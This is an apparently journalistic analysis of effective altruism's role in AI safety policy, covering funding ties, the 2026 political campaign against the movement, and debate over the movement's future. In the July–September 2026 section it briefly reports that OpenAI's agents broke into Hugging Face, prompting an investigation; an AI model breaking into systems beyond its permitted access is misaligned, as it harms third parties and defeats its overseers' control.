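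Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight told Bordelon that fellows shouldn't work on issues where their funder has policy interests. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought paying fellows through Horizon seemed designed to hide these ties. He compared the arrangement to a pro-Israel lobby using a separate foundation to pay for foreign policy experts in Congress.

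Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, replied that the fellowship had no particular policy goals. He said Horizon didn't screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk or direct them to particular offices. He pointed out that other organisations, such as the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also pay for congressional fellows. The evidence on screening is mixed. In a document last updated in August 2022, Open Philanthropy said the programme would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but it also said that it valued "ideological diversity" and expected no particular worldview.

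Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune that Open Philanthropy was "covertly" wielding influence. "Covertly" is too strong, since Horizon listed its fellows and their hosts on its website. Skaggs's complaint about the money is harder to dismiss. Zwetsloot didn't answer when Bordelon asked how much of Horizon's current funding came from Open Philanthropy. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, lists about $30 million in grants to Horizon from 2022 to 2024. Good Ventures gave 39 per cent of that. Most of the rest came through three charities that manage donor-advised funds, so the public can't tell whose money it was. Horizon says it has many donors, but these filings don't show whether it does.

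Horizon's placements don't look partisan. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, nine fellows had worked for Republicans in Congress and six for Democrats. Two Horizon fellows had worked on export controls, which limit China's access to advanced chips. Jim Banks, a Republican senator who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill to give American buyers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. His office didn't say whether the fellow had helped with it. A source close to Horizon told the newspaper that the fellows disagreed about export controls and about effective altruism itself.

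### Who benefits from regulation?

The other accusation in 2023 was *regulatory capture*, in which companies shape their industry's rules to protect themselves from competitors. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Bordelon that only a few companies could cope with a licensing system, so it would strengthen OpenAI and Anthropic.

People with ties to Open Philanthropy were promoting AI licensing. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the think-tank RAND, emailed a licensing plan to several people and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said this was because the plan wasn't final. Open Philanthropy gave RAND more than $15 million that spring, and in September RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, joined the trust that helps to govern Anthropic. RAND said it doesn't let funders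 influence its conclusions.

Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden the richest companies and give smaller ones an advantage. Whether he or Raji is right depends on who would need a licence. If complying cost $10 million a year, it would take 0.02 per cent of revenue from a company that earns $50 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $20 million. If the law covered only companies that spend over $1 billion on training a model, the start-up would pay nothing. But it would face the cost if it grew large enough to challenge the leaders, which is what Raji feared.

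The companies disagreed about licensing. Altman had urged Congress to require licences, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed them in June 2023 because they looked like "picking winners".

Raji wanted Congress to deal with the harms AI was already causing. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became Trump's AI adviser, used the accusation of regulatory capture to argue against regulation. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of frightening people to get rules that would hurt start-ups. He also calls organisations linked to effective altruism part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". He argues that the tougher rules they want could make the United States less competitive, according to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026).

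Sacks's argument can explain why an AI company might welcome regulation, but it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary, because a company can profit from a rule that is also necessary.

### July to September 2026

The dispute became national after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The dates below come mainly from Scribner, The Stanford Review (a student newspaper critical of the movement), and Curi and Caputo's *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (2026).

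| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI's part in the break-in becomes public |
| 23 July | Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduce AI bills in the House |
| 28 July | About 1,300 employees of leading AI companies sign the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* |
| 26 August | METR and Redwood publish their investigation of the break-in |
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon announces his resignation from Anthropic |
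| 12 September | Dario Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier* |
| 14 September | Trump calls fears of an AI takeover a "hoax" |
| By 15 September | The Pentagon posts "Americanism, not effective altruism" |
| 24 September | Axios reports on a memo about the movement |

In their letter, the employees asked the government to slow the automation of AI development. In his resignation post, Coxon wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing towards superintelligence. Four days later Amodei called on the government and the American companies to coordinate and limit the pace of development. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind broadly agreed with him.

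Trump told Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that "the robots will not be taking over". The Pentagon put its slogan on a picture of Trump saluting. Emil Michael, an under secretary there, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Singer thinks this interview was the first public attempt to blame effective altruism for Amodei's appeal. By 17 September, *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) was describing an organised effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

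The Pentagon also had an older quarrel with Anthropic, which in February had refused to lift its restrictions on using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that operate without human intervention. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, has accused effective altruists of "sanctimonious rhetoric" meant to force the American military into submission. His complaint makes more sense as a reaction to those restrictions than to predictions about extinction.

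The memo is less official than the Pentagon's posts. A political adviser to Trump from outside the White House wrote it, and it circulated among White House staff. The adviser accuses the movement of having "built the AI-doom pipeline" and names Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who built its network. A section called "The Anthropic knot" covers Daniela's marriage to Karnofsky and the family's other ties. The memo also brings up abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, without directly connecting Amodei to any of them.

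According to the memo, the movement puts "foreigners over citizens" and "shrimp over families". The charge about foreigners distorts effective altruists' belief in impartiality, which means counting a stranger abroad equally with a fellow citizen.

The criticism about shrimp draws on animal welfare research by Rethink Priorities, which has tried to compare how much different species can suffer or flourish. DataRepublican, a conservative researcher and blogger, reads its estimates as giving 32 shrimps the same moral weight as one human, though she admits that Rethink Priorities doesn't present them as absolute measures of worth. People farm and kill hundreds of billions of shrimps a year, so even a very small weight for each produces a large total. But the movement doesn't put shrimps before families in its budget, since it spends far more on global health than on all animals combined.

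### Why pick on effective altruism?

The Trump administration feared that slowing AI down would help China and hurt the stock market, which AI shares had lifted. In *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) argues that attacking the movement let opponents of regulation discredit public worry about AI before Congress could act on it. Politicians find it easier to mock people for caring about the welfare of shrimp than to explain why an AI company's own staff are frightened of the technology.

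The movement is also an easy target for Republicans. About 70 per cent of respondents to a 2024 survey of its members leaned left, and most were young, white, male and highly educated. People close to the Trump administration told Axios that Amodei's politics and his focus on AI safety made him a convenient opponent before the midterm elections. White House officials had earlier advised against a meeting between Trump and Amodei, and one told Axios that Amodei was "a little too weird" for the president.

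AI safety doesn't divide Americans neatly by party. In May 2026 more than 60 of Trump's supporters, including his former strategist Steve Bannon, signed a letter from a group called Humans First asking him to have the government examine and approve the most powerful models before release. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that effective altruists had played a part in the group's origins. Some of Trump's allies suspected the group of being a front for wealthy donors. Some Democrats are just as hostile to effective altruism. One donor who has invested in an AI company told Axios that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" and "dangerous".

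The attacks don't seem to have reassured the public. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63 per cent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. She thinks hostility to AI has grown since the campaign began, but the campaign may not be the cause, because the break-in and Coxon's post had already given people reasons to worry. Even in March, before either event, 66 per cent of American adults told the pollster Ipsos that AI development should slow down.

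### Was there a coordinated campaign?

According to DataRepublican, the suspicion began when Democrats, AI executives and safety researchers quickly shared Coxon's post, and conservative commentators wondered whether someone had planned it. The commentators looked up who funded METR and similar groups and kept finding links to effective altruism.

The Stanford Review made the most detailed version of the case. It alleges a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown, and it documents dozens of links. Several of the links it reports are correct, but some are misleading:

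| Claim in The Stanford Review | Check |
|---|---|
| METR began inside Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center | Correct. METR's own history describes the separation in 2023 |
| Coefficient is one of Redwood's largest donors | Correct. It gave Redwood $36.6 million in November 2025 |
| Page Hedley, who helps lead a group behind the employees' letter, worked at Longview, which got $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund | Misleading. By the Review's own dates he joined in 2024, and the Future Fund's staff had resigned in 2022 |
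| Jaan Tallinn founded and leads the Future of Life Institute | Only partly right. He is one of several co-founders, and the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre have led it |

The Review also lists old EA Forum accounts, marriages and past relationships. These show that many of the people involved know one another, which nobody disputes.

There was certainly some coordination. A letter with 1,300 signatures needs an organiser, and two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, openly supported this one. Coxon had clearly prepared his announcement with the press, because the Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he posted. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet three people shared the post within 15 minutes, including Encode AI's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, and Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027*. They may have known about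 the post in advance, or they may have read the interview and looked for it.

This is the Review's best evidence, but it concerns only one resignation. Anyone who leaves a famous company to warn the world will probably talk to a newspaper and to sympathetic friends first. The Review's larger claim is that one network planned to use the break-in, the letter and the resignation together, and it supports this mainly with the order of events. But each event also gave people a reason for what they did next. Lieu had said in 2024 that he would need to know what the threat was before he could support legislation on advanced AI. The break-in gave him an example, which he cited when he introduced his bill.

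The Review also points out that Anthropic was the largest contributor to Obernolte's campaign committee and the second largest to Lieu's. The donations are a good reason to check whether their bills favour Anthropic, but they are weak evidence of a plot, because both men were already leading Congress's work on AI and companies often give to politicians who deal with their industry. Obernolte's bill was also an amended version of an existing one, so he can't have started it in response to the break-in.

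Some of the facts also make a plot seem less likely. OpenAI's agents caused the incident, and OpenAI chose to invite METR and Redwood to investigate. Coxon accused Anthropic of gambling with people's lives just as it was preparing to sell shares to the public, which a company directing the campaign would hardly have wanted. DataRepublican suggests as a motive that new rules could protect the leading companies from competition just before they go public. But neither she nor the Review has published a message or a payment that shows Anthropic had any part in Coxon's decision.

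### What shared funding shows

Critics find the same donors behind many AI safety groups because the field has few large donors. If four out of five organisations in a field receive money from one foundation, there is a 64 per cent chance that two picked at random both do. A common donor is therefore almost no evidence that two organisations planned something together. Better evidence would be a grant for a specific action, a draft shared between organisations, or a message showing that someone knew about an event before it happened.

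But shared funding means the groups' opinions aren't independent. A foundation worried about AI funds people who are also worried, and they tend to react to the same news in the same way without anyone telling them to. In 2023 a senator could hear about AI risk from RAND, Georgetown's CSET, the Center for a New American Security and a Horizon fellow in her own office. Open Philanthropy had funded all four, so their opinions were less separate than she might have thought. CSET says it decides for itself what to study and recommend. Even if that is true, Open Philanthropy helped decide which experts were in Washington for the senator to ask.

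Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who helped write the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Bordelon that this influence was "all kind of hidden". He compared it with the network Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, had built in Washington. By 2024 opponents of strict AI rules were lobbying too, in a loosely coordinated effort that included IBM, Meta, Nvidia and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

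Some critics also exaggerate the sums. A report by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, says that a network centred on Coefficient has spent $5.9 billion. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes the New York Post's article about the report and calls the article deceptive. Most of the $5.9 billion can't have gone to AI safety, since Coefficient committed only $351 million to that in 2025 and less than half as much the year before. The Post also gives a total of $611 million for candidates, political groups and AI safety organisations combined, so readers can't tell how much went into politics.

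Students have criticised how the movement recruits. In November 2026 The Harvard Salient's *The Effective Altruism Trojan Horse at Harvard* accused the Centre for Effective Altruism of paying recent graduates to sit in on classes and convert undergraduates. It cites a Centre job advertisement for people who can build rapport with 18-year-olds and judge which ideas will attract the most of them. The Centre was open about the job, but a student could still reasonably want to know that the friendly person next to her is paid to recruit her.

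### The replies

Singer at first took the Pentagon's slogan for satire. He wondered why an administration that had created a Department of Government Efficiency would object to effectiveness. He describes the memo as an opposition research file, and it calls him the movement's philosophical reference point. He thinks this exaggerates his importance. He also complains that the memo's author collected his most controversial statements on unrelated subjects without giving his reasons for them or showing that they had influenced the movement. He is more worried that Trump is making AI safety a partisan issue, as he did with climate change, and that this will prevent the international cooperation needed to control the technology.

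Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism was more conciliatory, telling AFP that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough" for people to misunderstand them in good faith, and that it could explain them better. He wanted to use the attention to open up, and said it would be false to equate effective altruism with AI safety. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, thought it was good that the movement had no leader, even though this sometimes meant nobody told its story. The lack of a leader also makes accusations of conspiracy harder to answer, because nobody can speak for everyone the critics call an effective altruist.

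A leader in The Economist, republished by the Hindustan Times, takes a position between the two sides. It says that attacks portraying effective altruists as undemocratic, dangerous or cultish are "too crude". It credits the movement with repeatedly predicting how fast AI would improve, and says that many recent accidents resemble scenarios from effective altruists' old blog posts. But it fears that effective altruists will eventually gain great power by controlling AI, and that many of them in Silicon Valley believe only they can be trusted with the technology.

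Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir, expresses a similar fear more harshly. Yáñez-Richards reports that Sankar compared concern about AI safety to Marxism-Leninism, because in both cases a small enlightened group wants to restrain everyone else for their own good. This is a fair warning against letting a few experts decide how fast AI develops, but if nobody slows the companies down, a few executives will decide how much risk everyone else must accept.

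DataRepublican's philosophical objection is that effective altruists don't need evidence that AI will kill everyone, because any chance above zero, multiplied by extinction, outweighs everything else. Some longtermist arguments do have this weakness, but Karnofsky rejected that reasoning in 2016, the year he made AI a priority for Open Philanthropy. DataRepublican also claims that nobody can meaningfully calculate the future, but if that is true, nobody can calculate that building superintelligence quickly is safe either.

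### Official action

The administration's campaign against the movement itself has consisted of speeches, interviews and posts. No federal investigation of the Centre for Effective Altruism, Coefficient Giving or Horizon appears to have become public by December 2026, and none of the three is known to have lost its tax-exempt status.

The House's treatment of another group of non-profits shows what official action against the movement could involve. RedState's *Congress Follows the Money Behind Anti-Data Center Push* (2026) reports that in July committees subpoenaed organisations they linked to Chinese interests, after the organisations refused to hand over documents. On 22 September, two Republican committee chairmen asked the Treasury and the tax authorities to investigate whether such groups had paid for opposition to American data centres and whether donor-advised funds had concealed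 foreign money. Their letter concerns a network around Neville Roy Singham, a businessman based in Shanghai, not effective altruism.

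## Is AI safety still part of effective altruism?

Trump's allies attack AI safety and effective altruism as though they were the same thing. Singer told AP that this was "a complete mischaracterization". He said AI safety was one element of the movement and, in his view, not the majority one. Robinson told AFP that AI safety currently gets more emphasis than any other cause.

Singer and Robinson were describing the movement itself. Whether the field of AI safety still belongs to it depends on what belonging means, since a field can rely on a movement's ideas, employ its people or depend on its money. When Karnofsky looked at the field in 2016, most of its organisations had links to effective altruism and there was little need to separate these three ties, but they no longer necessarily occur together.

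### MacAskill's three futures

In an October 2025 essay, MacAskill described two futures that other people expected or wanted for the movement, and argued for a third.

In one of them, effective altruism is a legacy movement that slowly fades. AI safety now has its own courses, offices and conferences, so a student worried about AI can go straight to them. On this view, the movement was useful for getting the field started, but the field no longer depends on it.

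Other people want the movement to return to global poverty and farmed animals and leave AI to specialists. Singer's hopes for the new AI fortunes fit this view, although he doesn't say anyone should stop working on AI. He told AP that the money promised by people at Anthropic and elsewhere could dramatically reduce extreme poverty, which affects about 800 million people, and do a lot about factory farming.

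MacAskill proposes keeping all the existing causes, including AI safety, and adding the much wider job of preparing society for a world after AGI. Even if engineers learn to make AI systems do what people intend, a small group could use those systems to seize power, or persuasive AI could make it hard for voters to know what is true. Somebody would also have to decide what character AI systems should have, whether they can suffer, and who may claim resources in space.

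He thinks these problems are extremely important and that hardly anyone works on them. He also thinks they suit people who compare problems by scale and change their minds quickly, as effective altruists try to do. He believes someone who goes into one of these areas will generally do more good than one more technical safety researcher. Effective altruists once used the same reasoning to favour AI safety over malaria, but AI safety is now less neglected.

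MacAskill works at Forethought, a research non-profit that studies many of these questions, so he is recommending his own field. He and his colleagues have spent the past year on subjects such as AI character and the deals people might offer to AI systems that don't share their goals.

The main weakness of his proposal is tractability. MacAskill has said he has no clue what a good society would look like with humans and trillions of far more capable AIs. He means this as a reason to start thinking about it now, but it is also a reason to doubt that a new graduate could make progress. The proposal also relies on AGI arriving fairly soon, whereas bed nets will save lives whatever happens with AI.

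Someone who expects the movement to fade could add that lawyers, economists and political scientists can study the concentration of power without calling themselves effective altruists, and that the name may put them off. MacAskill's best answer is that few of them were studying it, but a foundation can pay them to start without a movement.

### 80,000 Hours chooses AGI

In *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, Niel Bowerman (2025) announced on 20 March that 80,000 Hours, one of the movement's central organisations, would put its new effort into helping people work on a safe transition to a world with AGI. His reasons were that the risks were serious, that fairly few people were working on them, and that AI companies might plausibly build AGI by 2030. The April version, 80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), instead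 gives the timeline as "within the next decade", a much weaker forecast.

80,000 Hours kept its older material online, but *80000 hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community* reports that about 80 per cent of its new podcasts and other content would be about AGI, and that it might stop promoting its pages on other causes. The post's author, who was young and new to the movement, thought the change might be justified but disliked the lack of consultation.

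The change matters because so many people join the movement through 80,000 Hours. In the 2024 EA Survey, 59 per cent of respondents said it had been important in getting them involved, more than for any other source. Among the newest members, about a quarter had first heard of effective altruism there. These figures are slightly inflated because 80,000 Hours also sent people to the survey, but without those people the 59 per cent only falls to 53. LessWrong, which used to fill this role, had introduced 39 per cent of respondents to the movement in 2014 but fewer than 10 per cent in 2024.

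Readers of the announcement asked whether people would still come to effective altruism through global health or animal welfare, and why 80,000 Hours hadn't set up a separate brand for AI careers. One warned that the organisation could lose credibility for years if AI progress levelled off. It would also look foolish if it correctly expected AGI by 2030 but had spent most of its time on something else.

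Jess Binksmith of 80,000 Hours defended the change partly as more honest, since an explicit focus makes it clearer what the organisation thinks is most pressing. This is a good point, because 80,000 Hours had ranked AI first for years and readers who took it for a neutral adviser were already mistaken. Binksmith also said the career guide should still be useful to people who choose other causes.

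Her colleague Arden Koehler replied to a critic who feared that people who focus on a means will lose sight of the good they meant to do. She saw some worrying signs of this in AI safety, but had also met people in the field who questioned whether its prevailing views were best for the world. She wanted more research comparing causes. She thought it would be hard to stay open to changing one's mind while focusing enough to get anything done, and called this challenge "fairly central to EA".

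By contrast, the Centre for Effective Altruism under Robinson recommitted in August 2024 to promoting the movement's principles instead of any one cause, though its board had been open to a different direction when it was looking for a new chief executive. Newcomers who want general career advice can also go to Probably Good, a separate organisation that covers many causes. A forum member counted 148 jobs that Probably Good had listed in four days, only ten of them in the AI safety category.

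### Decline and recovery

After FTX collapsed, participation in the Centre for Effective Altruism's programmes fell moderately in both 2023 and 2024. The Centre reports that participation rose by 20 to 25 per cent in 2025 at every level of involvement, from newsletter readers to the most committed, against a target of 7.5 to 10 per cent. For 2026 it aimed for growth of at least 10 to 15 per cent, keeping the target low so that staff could prepare for faster growth from 2027. If it meets that target, participation in 2026 will be roughly 30 to 45 per cent higher than in 2024.

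The Centre achieved the 2025 growth with almost no increase in like-for-like spending. It held its largest EA Global conference without lowering its admission standards. At the New York conference that year, 41 people took the 10% Pledge and 37 took a trial version. The Centre says these 78 people were 8 per cent of attendees, which implies that just under 1,000 people attended.

These figures cover only people who use the Centre's own programmes, and they rose partly because the Centre offered more programmes. For example, it ran nine EA Summits instead of three and started an online careers bootcamp. There was clearly demand for more events, but we can't tell from these figures how many people consider themselves effective altruists. We can't tell from the surveys either, because the number of answers depends heavily on how widely people share the survey. The 2022 *EA Survey* got about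 3,000 answers to its questions on causes, compared with about 1,850 in 2024.

The political attacks of 2026 don't seem to have reversed the recovery. "We're on an up right now," Robinson told AFP, pointing to attendance at EA Global in New York in mid-October. AFP's article doesn't give the attendance figure, so it can't be compared with the previous year's.

University students who worry about AI no longer have to start with an effective altruism group. At MIT, for example, they can take MIT AI Alignment's course instead. AI safety groups may have taken some of the keenest students, but effective altruism groups haven't disappeared. Astral Codex Ten's *College EA Meetups Everywhere*, a post on a blog popular with rationalists, lists 79 effective altruism meetups at universities in 15 countries for the autumn of 2026. A meetup doesn't necessarily show that a group is active, and the post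 advises organisers to plan for the first fifteen minutes, "when there are three people". Some groups had evidently faded, since the Centre says that it revived several in 2025, including the one at Stanford.

### Members who work on something else

In 2026 Matt Reardon, who has worked as an adviser at 80,000 Hours, wrote a forum post arguing for a revival of the movement. A member who doesn't work on AI replied that their values hadn't changed, but being part of the community no longer helped them do good. At EA Global, they said, they mostly talked to people who couldn't help with their work or who looked down on it.

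The member gave Forethought as an example. It used to be the Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research, which paid for dozens of doctoral students from different fields to spend a month together in Oxford studying how to improve the world with scarce resources. It now has its own researchers and concentrates on the transition to superintelligent AI. For someone working outside AI, the change meant one fewer fellowship and fewer colleagues.

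The member also claimed that money for other causes had "dried up", but another reader showed that this was wrong. Coefficient and GiveWell were both giving more, and Founders Pledge had moved $140 million in 2024, up from $25 million in 2022. The member conceded the point about large organisations but said that individuals had far fewer grants and fellowships to apply for than five years earlier. Both can be right, since larger grants for causes such as bed nets do not fund fellowships for individuals.

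Many members who work in other fields agree that AI is the most important problem, but they don't want to start again. They have doctorates, jobs and contacts in their own fields, in some cases because they followed the movement's advice ten years ago. A global health specialist who can go to only two conferences a year will probably learn more at global health conferences.

Reardon replied that this had always been true of specialists. In his view, the community helps people decide what to work on early in their careers, and later mainly helps them stay motivated and generally informed about the world's problems. But he conceded that the people who run 80,000 Hours and the Centre have mostly lost interest in views about causes that don't assume AI will transform the world, although they still invite people from other causes to their events.

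The member's broader criticism was that a community can't be stable if it values its methods above its conclusions but treats AI safety as a settled conclusion. Among ordinary members, the conclusion isn't settled. In *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, about 70 per cent of respondents rated AI risk as a top or near-top priority, and about 70 per cent said the same of global health. The survey also asked how they would divide the movement's resources:

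| Average share of resources | Highly engaged | Less engaged |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term causes, including catastrophic risks | 38.9% | 29.7% |
| Helping people in the near term | 29.6% | 45.8% |

Even highly engaged members would give well under half to long-term causes. The member's complaint therefore fits some of the central organisations better than it fits the membership. But those organisations choose the speakers, write the career advice and decide whom to train.

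### Should people use the name?

Many organisations that grew out of the movement now avoid its name. BlueDot doesn't mention effective altruism in its recent descriptions of itself, and Anthropic's founders say they aren't part of it. Berger told Smith that the label has "a lot of baggage", although he still believes in using evidence and reason to help others as much as possible. He said many of Coefficient's staff come from outside the movement, such as a vaccine developer who simply wants better vaccines.

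In Reardon's account, once the movement had billions of dollars to spend and broad agreement on AI, it needed accountants and managers more than converts. It could recruit them faster by asking only that they take AI risk seriously, with "no pledges, no veganism, no evidential decision theory" (a theory of rational choice that some members like to debate). Some people therefore tried to build a professional AI safety "field" in place of a community. Reardon thinks this was a worthwhile experiment. Then FTX collapsed, and nearly everyone embarrassed by the movement moved into the field at once.

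He wants people to use the name again, partly because denying the connection looks silly, but mainly because he thinks the movement produces better leaders. When he asks the people he most admires how they came to this work, they usually say they wanted to do good, read Singer and old 80,000 Hours articles, and argued about the philosophy until they had their own view of the world. He doubts that a comfortable research job with a narrow brief will produce people like that, and he expects arguments about AI that leave out values to put off many talented people.

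His evidence is weak, because the people he admires mostly entered the field when there was hardly any other way in. Another reader suggested the community grew out of circumstances that no longer exist, so nobody can recreate it by reviving the name. A third thought half the potential audience now sees AI as clearly the biggest issue and the other half sees it as clearly overhyped, which makes it hard to design an event for both. Reardon thinks people should be able to disagree about this and still work together.

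The effective altruism name also keeps attracting new controversy. Manifund, which raises money for the movement's projects, recently hired Caroline Ellison, the convicted former head of Bankman-Fried's trading firm, for its administrative staff. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) reports that the hire caused considerable uproar. A security engineer who wants to protect AI models from theft can reasonably prefer not to have to defend that decision.

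An organisation can tell the public who founded it and who funds it without requiring anyone to identify as an effective altruist, though. It can still hire people who have never heard of Singer. Disclosure would answer critics who call the network hidden, but it wouldn't create the movement Reardon wants.

### Ideas, people and money

The ideas that made AI safety a priority came largely from effective altruism and related communities in Oxford and on LessWrong, and they still matter to the movement's members. In the 2024 survey, people who rated AI risk highly were more likely to be longtermists and to support interventions with a low chance of a very large benefit. One reader asked why anyone would treat AI as a long-term cause if it might be dangerous within ten years. The survey team replied that respondents who rated AI highly also gave almost twice as large a share of resources to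 long-term causes.

But people outside the movement can now see the need for AI safety without accepting its philosophy. Someone who has read about the break-in at Hugging Face doesn't need a theory about future generations to want safer AI, and an engineer can test a model for deception without believing that strangers count equally. The field therefore depends much less on effective altruism's ideas than it did in 2016. MacAskill's newer causes still depend on them heavily, because few people will devote a career to the welfare of digital minds, for example, unless they already think that morality extends far beyond the people around them.

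It is harder to say how many people in the field belong to the movement, because nobody seems to have asked a representative sample of AI safety workers. The EA Survey covers effective altruists' views on AI. Many of the field's leaders came through the movement, but newer recruits are probably more mixed. BlueDot alone has trained more people than the movement's estimated active membership in 2020, so many of its students have probably never been active members. The number also depends on how membership is defined, since a researcher might have read 80,000 Hours and taken a grant from Coefficient without ever going to a meeting.

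The financial connection is the strongest. Coefficient gives far more money to independent AI safety groups than any other funder, and many of these non-profits would shrink or close without its grants.

About half of effective altruism's money still goes to global health, including bed nets for people outside the movement, so Jacobin is wrong about the movement's giving as a whole when it argues that effective altruists' generosity "increasingly ends at other effective altruists". The claim is closer to the truth for AI safety, where donors, grantmakers and grantees often know one another. Even there, grants pay for research that may benefit people outside the network, so it is fairer to judge them by the quality of that research.

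Coefficient's money is less clearly the movement's money than it used to be. Berger says that no community has a "monopoly on doing good well", but Coefficient still pays for much of the movement's infrastructure. The Centre's conferences and many AI safety groups therefore depend on Coefficient, but not on each other. Most AI safety researchers could continue their work if Coefficient stopped funding the conferences, but the movement couldn't raise enough from its other members to replace Coefficient's funding for AI safety.
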